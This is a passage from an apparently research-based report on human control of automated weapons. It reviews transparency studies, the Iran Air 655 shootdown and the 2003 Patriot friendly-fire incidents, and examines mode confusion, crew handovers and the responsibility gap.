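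In the attack on the truck, the line "missile 1, truck 3" makes the plan observable, the countdown makes it predictable and the abort button makes it directable. A system can be observable and predictable without being directable. If the link from the ground to the aircraft failed but the return link still worked, the pilot could watch the attack and know when the missile would be released, but could not prevent it.

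The US Marine Corps used these ideas in Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC), a programme to make robots members of a fireteam, a small infantry unit. Early UTACC research dealt with teammates near each other. *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Human Machine Communication* (Fout and Ploski, 2018) examines what changes when units further up the chain of command also need to follow what the team is doing. A company commander can't watch the robot stop or turn as a Marine beside it can, and so depends on what the interface passes on.

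The programme aims to add machines without adding to Marines' mental workload. Fout and Ploski propose judging a machine much as the Corps judges a Marine, with measures of performance for the task and measures of effectiveness for progress towards the objective. The difference matters for displays because a robot that reports every vehicle within five seconds would score well on performance but could overwhelm the commander with reports and leave the unit worse off.

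In *USMC Vertical Takeoff and Landing Aircraft*, Drake, Gatlin and colleagues (2022) applied coactive design to a future Marine aircraft whose crew would launch a drone in flight. The crew, the drone and a ground control station would scout an area and coordinate strikes. Drake and colleagues broke the mission into tasks such as observing, assessing, reporting and destroying, then into subtasks, and listed the capacities each subtask requires. For each capacity, they compared two ways to divide the work. Johnson's method uses colours to show whether a party can do the work alone, can do it but not reliably, needs help, or cannot do it.

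The same analysis can produce requirements for the example aircraft. Confirming that a truck is a legitimate target requires detecting it, recognising its type and knowing who is using the road that day. The software can detect the truck and can recognise its type fairly reliably, but only the pilot is likely to hear on the radio that an aid convoy is passing. The interface therefore has to show the pilot which truck the software has chosen, early enough to compare it with the radio report, and let the pilot remove it from the list.

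This makes the method useful for finding gaps, but the result depends on how accurate the ratings are. If engineers rate the identification software as fully reliable, the analysis will show no need for the pilot to check its labels, and the finished screen may give the pilot no way to do so.

### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, presents a second framework. It builds on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which describes how people perceive the elements of a situation, understand what they mean together and project what will happen next. The framework turns these three steps into three levels of information about an agent, meaning software that plans or acts with some independence.

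Level 1 is the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. For the example aircraft, the screen might show that the software is following truck 3 and proposes missile 1. Level 2 adds the reasoning and constraints behind the proposal, for example that truck 3 is the closest and the other two are near a school. Level 3 adds the projected outcome and its uncertainty. The screen might show an 85% chance of a hit and that the truck's position could be wrong by six metres.

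Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues do not require an interface to show all three. They suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. Skipping the reasoning is reasonable for a change of route but riskier for a missile launch, because the pilot might not notice that the target was identified from one blurred frame of video.

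The model is meant to help operators accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. Chen and colleagues classify the possible results as follows; the examples here are from driving.

| Recommendation | Operator's response | Classification | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Proper use (hit) | Attacks the military truck |
| Right | Overrides or wrongly adjusts | Disuse (miss) | Lets the military truck go |
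| Wrong | Accepts | Misuse (false alarm) | Attacks a bus |
| Wrong | Overrides and corrects | Proper disuse (correct rejection) | Notices the bus and holds fire |
| Wrong | Overrides but adjusts wrongly | Error | Notices the bus and picks another civilian vehicle |

The terms in brackets come from signal detection theory and do not describe whether a weapon hits its target. If the software correctly recommends holding fire and the pilot agrees, that also counts as a hit.

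Chen and colleagues expect operators to trust unreliable software less once they can see how it works, and they count this as a success. A supplier who reports only that a new display increased operators' trust has therefore left out the more important finding, whether the software deserved that trust.

The three levels cover an agent's plan in more detail than its permissions. A limit could appear among the constraints at level 2, but the model does not require the screen to show how long the operator has to stop the plan or whether an abort command can still get through. Coactive design covers this better because it treats directability as a separate requirement.

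### What happened when operators saw more

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the three-level model with people who used a computer to direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second choice. Participants completed three blocks of eight missions, each block with a different level of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Someone who always accepted the agent's advice would therefore have been right in 62.5% of missions.

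Performance, trust and perceived usability all rose with transparency, without increases in workload or response time. The researchers had reason to expect both to increase, because in earlier studies operators made better decisions but worked harder and responded more slowly. One possible explanation is that participants who could see the agent's reasoning did not have to reconstruct it themselves.

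For weapons, an overall score like this can mislead unless researchers also report correct acceptances and correct rejections separately. Suppose that with a plain screen, an operator accepts 95% of right recommendations and rejects 40% of wrong ones. With a detailed screen, the same operator becomes more suspicious, accepting 85% of the right ones and rejecting 60% of the wrong ones. When the agent is wrong three times in eight, the two screens score almost the same:

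Plain: 5 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.40 = 5.95 correct decisions out of 8.

Detailed: 5 × 0.85 + 3 × 0.60 = 6.05 correct decisions out of 8.

If the software is wrong only 5 times in 100, the operator makes about 92 correct decisions in 100 with the plain screen and about 84 with the detailed one, but approves three wrong targets with the plain screen and two with the detailed one. Which screen is better depends on whether the commander will accept losing more real targets to avoid one wrongful attack.

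In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) looked more closely at wrongful acceptance. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. The screen combined a map, messages and several camera feeds. The researchers measured how often participants accepted wrong recommendations and rejected right ones, recorded how long the decisions took, and tracked participants' eye movements.

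In their first experiment, participants had information about the current route only. Seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent, so it helped against automation bias. When the researchers added ambiguous information, complacency increased again, performance fell, and participants' trust matched the agent's reliability less well. For instance, a screen might show that an ambush warning is four hours old without indicating whether such warnings are still useful after four hours. An operator who cannot tell may simply go along with the agent.

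A second experiment gave participants information about both the current route and the proposed alternative. The agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more, plausibly because people who know about both routes have less need for an agent to explain which is better. This also suggests that part of the benefit in the first experiment came from giving people information they lacked about the roads. A designer might sometimes get the same benefit by showing the operator the alternative route.

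Other results conflict too. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies for the Australian defence department's research organisation. Operators generally performed better when they saw an agent's reasoning, but in some studies additional information worsened their performance. Response time and reported workload seemed largely unaffected. Only one of the five studies, by Selkowitz and colleagues, measured situation awareness, which improved when participants saw the agent's reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when the display also included uncertainty.

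The studies disagree most about whether showing a machine's uncertainty raises trust. According to Bhaskara, trust increased in the Mercado experiment only when participants saw uncertainty, while in the Selkowitz experiment showing the machine's reasoning raised trust but showing uncertainty did not. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, also report that adding uncertainty did not raise trust further, and that greater transparency need not increase workload. Selkowitz co-authored that paper, so it may not be independent confirmation.

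An interface that is easier to use does not necessarily lead to better decisions. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) tested an interface for managing uncrewed vehicles. When the screen showed uncertainty, usability appeared to fall, but operators performed better and relied more on key parts of the interface. People may dislike being reminded that the software could be wrong, but make better choices because of the reminder. An armed force that selected displays based on operators' preferences could therefore end up with the worse one.

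All this evidence is fairly narrow. Chen worked on all five studies that Bhaskara reviewed, so the field had little independent replication at that point. The tasks in those studies were also very different from combat, as was the robot flag game. A participant who can take time over a convoy's route may behave differently from a pilot with nine seconds left.

A more recent preliminary study, *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026), used a simulator of the Rafale, a French fighter, but did not settle the question. Participants attacked ground targets, refuelled in flight, avoided missile defences and used information from a drone. They flew two missions with no assistance, two with a simple autopilot, and two with an AI that recommended that it take over altitude and heading. Participants could accept or reject the recommendation.

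| | No assistance | Autopilot | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

These results favour assistance, but the study varied how much the machine did, not how much explanation the display gave. The percentages for missed strikes are consistent with as few as 24 planned strikes in each condition, with 8, 3 and 2 misses. The autopilot and AI conditions would then differ by only one miss. The study's outline also lists the flights in a fixed order, with the AI last in each round of three. If participants flew in that order, practice could explain some of the improvement.

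### A planning screen for fighter pilots

If too much information can hurt, a designer has to decide what to leave out. In *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026) of the German Aerospace Center propose a method for deciding this. They designed a screen for a fighter pilot who directs several drones. Planning software proposes what each drone should do, and the pilot supervises the plan, chooses between alternatives or changes one.

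An abstraction hierarchy built with military pilots arranges information from a system's purpose at the top to its physical parts at the bottom.

| Level | Information | When the pilot sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected success of the whole mission | Always |
| 2 | Compliance with the objectives; risk | Always |
| 3 | Tasking, timing and use of resources; risk to the pilot's own aircraft, the drones and friendly forces, and risk of a mishap | Always |
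| 4 | Physical functions, such as flight and weapon performance | On demand |
| 5 | Physical parts, such as engines and hydraulics | On demand |

Bars and percentages represent the first two levels, and icons represent the third. A light grey icon means no problem, yellow means a moderate problem and red means a serious one. The pilot clicks an icon for details. Clicking on timing, for example, opens a schedule of every drone's tasks.

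The design is a compromise between two older approaches. Ecological interface design displays every level all the time, which risks clutter. The dark display shows nothing unless something is wrong, so the pilot sees little of how a healthy plan is meant to work.

Ernst and colleagues illustrate the screen with an example of a strike on an airfield. When a surface-to-air missile system appears near the runway, the risk to the drones rises and the expected success of the current plan falls. The software then offers two alternative plans. The pilot can compare their bars and icons side by side and see on a map which of the eight drones would attack which target under each plan. The choice may depend on values, because one plan could destroy more targets while the other loses fewer drones.

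A single number at the top makes the screen quick to read but can hide the trade-off between compliance and risk. One example shows 60% compliance with the objectives, 80% risk and 40% overall success. Ernst and colleagues describe the overall figure as the sum of the two below it but do not give a formula. Averaging the 60% with the 20% left after subtracting the risk from 100% gives 40%, so that may be the rule. If it is, a plan with 90% compliance and 90% risk would score (90 + 10) ÷ 2 = 50%, and so would a plan with 10% compliance and 10% risk. A pilot would have to look at the second level to tell a very dangerous attack that meets most of its objectives from a fairly safe one that achieves almost nothing.

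The screen is also better at showing whether a plan is working than what the software is allowed to do. The top three levels don't represent permissions, such as whether a drone can release a weapon without approval. A designer could add permissions to the always-visible information, since a change in them can matter even when every icon is grey.

In earlier simulations that tested the same design approach, airline and drone pilots identified abnormal states accurately and found the displays clear. Ernst and colleagues consulted several fighter pilots while designing this screen but have not yet evaluated it with any.

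### Iran Air Flight 655

A screen can show correct data that still fails to reach the person who decides. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, then among the most advanced combat systems at sea, and its captain gave the order to fire, so a human was in the loop.

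The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined the ship's recorded data, which showed the airliner climbing steadily inside a commercial airway and transmitting a civilian transponder code. But crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship and identified it as a likely Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, the aircraft had taken off from an airfield that military aircraft also used, and it did not respond to radio warnings. The missiles struck about seven minutes after take-off.

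Investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led crew members to distort what they read. The display made this easier because the large screens showed the aircraft's position and heading, but its altitude appeared as a number on a smaller readout. A single reading of 11,000 feet does not show whether an aircraft is climbing, so an operator had to compare readings over time while following the battle. The published report recommended looking into ways to show on the large screens whether a contact is ascending or descending.

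In terms of Chen's model, Aegis supplied the basic facts, and the crew had to work out what they meant and project what would happen next. An upward arrow beside the contact would have removed one step of that work and might have made the captain doubt what he was hearing. But it might have made no difference, because a crew that expects an attack can explain away an arrow as easily as a number.

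The identification as a fighter also involved a military transponder code reported by an operator. The code may have come from another aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. If so, it was real but was attributed to the wrong aircraft. A screen that shows only "military code received" would allow the same error, while one that also shows where the signal came from would give the crew a chance to catch it.

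### When an explanation comes too late

In the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) report *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) treats interfaces as one means of human control over autonomous weapons, alongside limits on the weapon and on where commanders use it, such as those in an engagement envelope. The interface becomes essential when those limits fail or the situation changes after launch, because operators use it to monitor the weapon and to override or deactivate it.

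Puscas's study, which draws on expert interviews and lessons from the car industry, finds that an interface gives effective control only if operators can achieve their goals with it and have had enough training. Directive 3000.09 also contains requirements for interfaces. Puscas expects usability and adequate training to become harder to achieve as weapons use more machine learning. More autonomy tends to make interfaces more complex, so operators need more training. If a system keeps learning in service, its operators would need further training to keep their expectations of it up to date.

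Many modern recognition programs are neural networks, which produce results through calculations on millions of adjustable numbers that nobody can follow step by step. A common answer is to have the dashboard show a simplified explanation, such as a picture highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Puscas considers such tools worthwhile but warns that they add complexity of their own, which can compromise human control.

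Lack of time is a large part of the difficulty. At 240 words a minute, a pilot with ten seconds to veto an attack could read 40 words, with no time left to look at the target. If requests from four aircraft arrived at once, the pilot could read only ten words about each. A highlighted picture is faster to take in but easier to misinterpret. The picture might show that the software relied on the vehicle's cab, which would reassure the pilot even though the software would have highlighted the same area on a bus.

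An explanation can also be wrong. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) points out that programs with explanations can be as opaque in practice as those without, and that explanations can create a false sense of security. He argues that a system that gives misleading explanations may lose more trust than one that gives none, because operators of the latter know they have to judge for themselves. When a decision takes seconds, operators therefore need to have gained much of their understanding before the mission starts.

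### Humans as handlers

Wood proposes that armed forces treat the operator of an opaque system like the handler of a combat dog. The handler cannot explain what goes on in the dog's brain, but after long training together can often tell when it is likely to misbehave, and decides when to let it off the leash. Wood argues that trust in machines can also rest more on familiarity than on transparency.

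A handler would work with a system from development through retraining. While developers train the software, the handler would learn what data they use and which mistakes it makes, and would try to trick or break it. In the field, the handler would judge whether conditions were safe and lawful for its use, halt a strike if they were not, and bear responsibility for the outcome. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining. Under most current arrangements, a crew would receive the software only once it was finished.

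One advantage of this proposal is speed. An experienced handler might see low winter sun on wet asphalt, know that the software mistakes buses for trucks in such scenes, and refuse consent at once without reading anything. The proposal also makes clear who is responsible, although it would be harsh to blame a handler for a fault that a supplier introduced in an update the night before.

Wood acknowledges several differences between dogs and software. A fault can spread through a network to many weapons at once, and no handler can be sure how a system will behave in a new environment. Soldiers may also become too attached to their robots. He cites reports of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve one, which defeats the purpose of sending a robot. He suggests pairing the handler with the program instead of the vehicle, so that the vehicle remains expendable.

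The comparison is also weak because a drone pilot sees only what the interface shows. A dog handler can see the animal's ears and posture, and the pilots and tank commanders in Wood's other examples, who sense that something is wrong, sit inside their machines. If a drone pilot's screen omits the signs that precede a failure, years of practice won't teach the pilot to notice them.

Rare faults are also difficult to learn from personal experience. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error on one flight in 500. About 67% of handlers, or (499/500)²⁰⁰, would not see the error in 200 training flights. They would go into combat with confidence that was justified except about the most important fault. Software has an advantage over dogs because every copy of the same version shares the same faults. If ten handlers pooled the records of their 200 flights each, the chance that none had seen the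 error would fall to about 2%. A shared log of failures could therefore be more useful than a close bond with one machine.

Wood calls the proposal a sketch and presents no trials of it. An experiment could compare two groups with equal hours of training: handlers who helped train and break a particular system, and operators who learned to use it from a manual. Both groups would then judge the system's recommendations in familiar and unfamiliar terrain. If the handlers were better than the operators at rejecting wrong recommendations, but only in familiar terrain, their intuition would be useful but there would need to be limits on where they relied on it.

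The researchers could then update the software without changing the screen and run the test again. A handler's instincts about the old version might be worse than having none with the new one, because the handler would still trust them.

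## What happens when it is unclear who or what has control?

An operator can know a machine well and still be mistaken about which mode it is in. Psychologists first studied this mistake, called mode confusion, closely in airliners, where pilots had to keep track of several automatic modes for climbing, descending and holding speed. Mode confusion probably contributed to the death of an American pilot when his own side shot him down in Iraq in 2003.

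### Mode confusion in the cockpit

In January 1992, an Airbus A320 hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, and 87 people died. The pilots used the same knob to set the descent in two modes. Entering "33" meant a slope of 3.3 degrees in one mode and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute in the other. At approach speed, a 3.3-degree slope is roughly 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft came down about four times as fast as the pilots probably intended. French investigators considered a mix-up between the modes likely but could not prove it.

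Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied airline pilots' use of such automation and found that even experienced crews could lose track of its mode. Their 1995 paper, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, highlights a newer kind of error than the one at Strasbourg. Flight computers had begun to change mode by themselves, for instance on reaching a chosen altitude, and pilots who had pressed nothing had no reason to check. They then failed to intervene when the aircraft needed correcting. An operator who manages a weapon by exception likewise lets it fire by not intervening.

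### Patriot's automatic mode

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic behind Patriot's automatic mode, which fires unless an operator stops it, to Safeguard, an American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. He argues that Safeguard's logic suited a nuclear war, in which commanders would accept almost any risk, but not the lower and more crowded airspace that Patriot defends. In automatic mode, a Patriot crew also had few chances to influence an engagement other than by stopping it.

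When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step. The apparent success of those engagements led the Army to rely on automatic mode. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning of the consequences, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

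### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The main public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry.

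The battery's crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The software's criteria for such missiles were broad, to cover the many types in use around the world, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The battery sent a friend-or-foe query and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure, but the cockpit didn't show it, so the aircrew thought the transponder was working. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used, although these would have helped only if that part of the transponder still had power.

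The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, referring to the crew's isolation, not to the software. Their rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They believed they were firing at a weapon that was about to hit them. The board found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its flight path was changing.

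Sources disagree on how long the crew could have waited. The board put the time to decide at about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction, which includes the Patriot missile's flight. A crew with a minute might radio its neighbour, but ten seconds leaves time for little more than accepting or rejecting what is on the screen.

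FlightGlobal reports that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks and engaged the aircraft at 25 kilometres. Assuming speeds of 800 metres per second for a missile and 200 for a descending jet, a missile would cover that distance in 31 seconds and the jet in 125. Waiting about half a minute would have shown which it was, but a missile would have hit the crew by then.

The published accounts also leave unclear which mode the Patriot battery was in. The British board says the crew decided to fire and launched the missile, which suggests that the system needed their consent. Hawley implies that Patriot units were running in automatic, in which case the crew would only have decided whether to stop the launch. Either way, the crew meant to destroy the target but were wrong about what it was, so the Tornado shootdown is a case of automation bias more than of mode confusion.

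### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before a unit fired. According to Hawley, Patriot units left the software in automatic but switched their launchers to standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. This gave people a veto, but it also meant that a routine order to ready the equipment could cause the system to fire.

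On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk, and was near Karbala in central Iraq. In his last e-mail home, he had named American Patriots as one of his main worries, as UPI (2003) reported. A Patriot radar now showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. At the battalion's command centre, the tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to be prepared to fire, but the batteries below him were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Three conditions had to hold for a launch:

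| | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| The software is in automatic | Yes | Yes |
| It has a track that it classifies as a missile | Yes | Yes |
| A launcher is ready | No | Yes |

The order met the last condition for automatic firing, and the first available launcher fired. Near the target's expected position, the interceptor switched on its seeker, detected no ballistic missile and locked on to White's aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would only have prepared the launchers. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

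US Central Command, which ran the war, published a different version, described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

| | Central Command | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| What the radar detected | White's aircraft, which operators took for a missile | A false track caused by interference |
| What the command centre ordered | The launch of two missiles | Launchers to ready |
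| Why the battery fired | It had an order to fire | The software was in automatic |
| Consequences for the crew | No disciplinary action warranted | An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director |

The last row may not be a contradiction, since a senior officer can reject a board's recommendation. But the other differences mean that the two accounts describe different kinds of accident. In Central Command's account, people decided to fire and were wrong about the target, much as with the Tornado, whereas in Hawley's nobody had yet decided to fire.

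Hawley's team read the inquiry reports and interviewed people who knew the system. Interference would also explain how operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster ballistic missile, which Central Command's summary did not explain. But Hawley published this account 14 years later, and it supports a warning he had been giving since 1992. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, noted that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these accidents. Mode confusion is therefore the likelier explanation for White's death, but it is not proven.

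### Where the inquiries put the weight

The British board listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado. Five concerned the Patriot battery: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, doctrine and training, isolation, and friend-or-foe procedures. The others were the aircraft's transponder, the planning of routes and airspace, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without a working transponder. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause (Caplin (2004)). The American investigation emphasised the transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed its rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

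The Defense Science Board criticized the identification system as a whole more harshly, reporting that its encrypted friend-or-foe mode had performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many exercises. A missing reply was therefore weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile. UPI reported more than 1,000 aircraft over Iraq a day. If only 1% of them had failed to answer a query, Patriot crews would have faced at least ten unresponsive friendly aircraft a day, compared with the nine ballistic missiles they engaged in all thirty days of fighting.

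The same imbalance explains how crews could trust software that was almost always right and still kill their own side. Patriot shot down two aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or one per 20,500. Yet those two shootdowns made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units. A crew watching friendly aircraft pass safely day after day would reasonably conclude that the software was reliable, but that experience is weak evidence of how often it is right when it reports a missile.

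The Defense Science Board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties. It considered the system's largely automatic operation suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, with changes to software, displays and training.

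### What changed, and the argument about training

The Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, reacted to White's death by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley reports that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017, although ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for approval. No more ballistic missiles came during the 2003 war, so the rule was not tested against them.

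A senior British commander also recommended a friend-or-foe check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The US Army added oversight of engagement decisions, put situations like those of 2003 into training, and taught crews to question the software's classifications. It also developed new software and a battalion-level Fire Coordination Center, which would take over the decision to fire from the small crews in control vans and give them a wider view of the airspace.

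The Army ran an operational test of the new software and the centre together in about 2006. According to Hawley, simulated friendly-fire losses were still far too frequent, as were the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network links. But the soldiers had not met their training objectives beforehand, so the test can't show how much of the failure was due to the design and how much to the crews.

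Hawley thinks the Army underestimated the need for training from the start. After 1991, it cut operators' training and put less experienced people in key positions because it assumed automation would make the job easier. The Army's own board criticised the emphasis on rote drills. A crew that has only practised the routine cannot tell when the software is wrong, and Hawley argues that a machine supervised by such a crew is fully automated in practice, whatever its official mode. He wants longer training built around difficult cases, and crews who stay in the job long enough to become expert. By 2017, the Army had added new scenarios but had not lengthened training much.

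Hawley's argument is in tension with his own doubts about the crew's job, which Major General Michael Vane, who asked for his study, described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that people can stay alert under such conditions, and calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system an unreasonable expectation in many respects. Training in hard cases can help a crew judge a suspicious track once they are looking at it, but probably can't keep them attentive for the hours before. It might well have helped the tactical director, who misunderstood how the system worked. A launcher that returned from standby in semi-automatic mode would have protected White even from a badly trained crew.

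### When an order or a mode misleads

The person who gave the order to the launchers meant "prepare", but in the software the order completed the conditions for firing. One proposed remedy for such misunderstandings is a read-back, in which the receiver repeats an order before carrying it out. An ordinary read-back would have failed here, because the battery would have answered "bringing launchers to ready" and everyone would have agreed on the words without learning what the system would do. The reply needed to state the effect: "Launcher ready, system in automatic, it will fire at the missile track."

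Air traffic controllers have relied on read-backs for decades, but none of the changes to Patriot that Hawley describes is this fuller kind of test. That reply takes about five seconds to speak. A crew with a minute has time for it, but it would use half the time of a crew with ten seconds.

A mode can also change without anyone ordering it, as it might when the example aircraft reaches the road. The usual remedy is to announce the change on the screen, as airliners already do. But in a 2007 study, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and found that the pilots often failed to notice automatic mode changes, or to check that a mode they had selected themselves was the one they got.

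Requiring the pilot to acknowledge each change before it takes effect would be a stronger safeguard. But pilots who had to acknowledge every camera movement would soon press the button without reading the prompt, so it makes sense to require acknowledgement only for changes that bring the aircraft closer to firing.

### What passes from one crew to the next

A new operator can inherit settings that nobody mentions. In April 2006, the pilot of an unarmed US border-patrol Predator B near Nogales, Arizona, had trouble with his console and moved control to the one beside it. A lever on the second console had been adjusting the camera. After the switch, it controlled the engine's fuel, and it was in the cut-off position, so the engine stopped and the aircraft crashed. A checklist was meant to prevent this by having the pilot match the levers before switching, but he did not follow it.

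In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the watch was changing over while the ship's friend-or-foe system malfunctioned and a helicopter landing limited its radar coverage. The jets appeared as unknown contacts. The watch team did not clearly understand which identification functions were working, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators also found that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain a clear understanding.

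These accounts show a crew losing track of its equipment around a handover, but not that it inherited a permission to fire. That permission could be passed on unnoticed if, for example, a ship's crew activated an automatic firing rule at 22:00 for an expected raid and then went off watch at midnight without mentioning it. Their replacements might supervise an armed system until 06:00 without knowing the rule was active.

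An expiry time would deal with this. If the rule lapsed after 30 minutes, the new watch would have to reactivate it and so would know about it. The danger is that a raid could arrive at 22:31, just after the rule had lapsed. A warning a few minutes before expiry would reduce that danger if someone had time to respond. Hawley does not mention expiry times among the changes to Patriot, so the experience since 2003 provides no evidence of how crews would cope with them.

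### Two stations, and silence

Confusion can also arise when everyone is on duty. Suppose a ground operator and a fighter pilot supervise the same drone, and each thinks the other is ready to abort its attack. NATO's handover messages stop both stations from controlling one payload at once, but they don't ensure that either person is watching it. The remedy is to put one named person in control, show that name on both stations' screens, and keep that person responsible until someone else accepts control aloud.

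Something similar seems to have happened in White's case, though with checking rather than control. According to Central Command, two batteries and the command centre each reported a missile, and each grew more confident because of the others' reports. Three reports are worth much more than one only if their errors are independent. If each report independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a thousand, but it would still be one in ten if a single source of error misled all three. The Fire Coordination Center was an attempt to put the decision in one place with a better overall view, so its disappointing trial is the nearest thing to a test of naming a single holder of control. But the trial also changed the software and the crew's tasks, so it is weak evidence about that remedy on its own.

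An operator who does not veto an attack may agree with it, may not have seen it, or may have lost the link, and software that fires unless stopped will fire in all three cases. This ambiguity can also affect how people judge the operator afterwards. The Army's board recommended the reprimand because, in its view, the tactical director had enough information to abort the interceptor in flight and did not. Hawley regards this as hindsight and doubts that the crew knew they were firing at an F/A-18.

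Under the Air Force's rule after White's death, a battery that heard nothing could not fire, whereas silence had previously meant that it could. This protects friendly aircraft but leaves whatever the battery is defending more exposed. A compromise would be to require explicit consent to fire at aircraft but let batteries fire at ballistic missiles unless told not to. However, this depends on the software telling the two apart, and in both accidents it reported a missile where there was none.

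Logs would help with all of these problems, though mostly afterwards, and one would not have stopped the interceptor. A timed record of the spoken order, the mode, the state of each launcher and the moment of firing could show whether the director ordered a launch or only readiness. Crews could also use such records in training to see how a system reached an unexpected state.

### Who is to blame

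Central Command disciplined nobody for either accident. White's father, a former combat pilot, said that he did not hold the young soldiers responsible. Three men died and no one was held at fault, so it can look as though the machine was blamed instead.

Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that sufficiently autonomous weapons would leave nobody who could fairly be held responsible for a war crime. He reasoned that programmers cannot foresee everything a learning machine will do, commanders cannot control its choices, and punishing the machine makes no sense. This argument fits Patriot poorly, because its software applied fixed criteria that people had written, in a mode that people had selected, and Hawley had warned in 1992 about the kind of failures that followed. Any responsibility gap in 2003 therefore had a cause other than the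 machine's unpredictability.

Under Australian military doctrine, cited in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, even when delegation is unclear. The paper proposes that commanders of autonomous systems control them in less detail and instead set the purpose and the acceptable risk, as they do for trusted human subordinates. This would make commanders answerable for many more actions that they never see.

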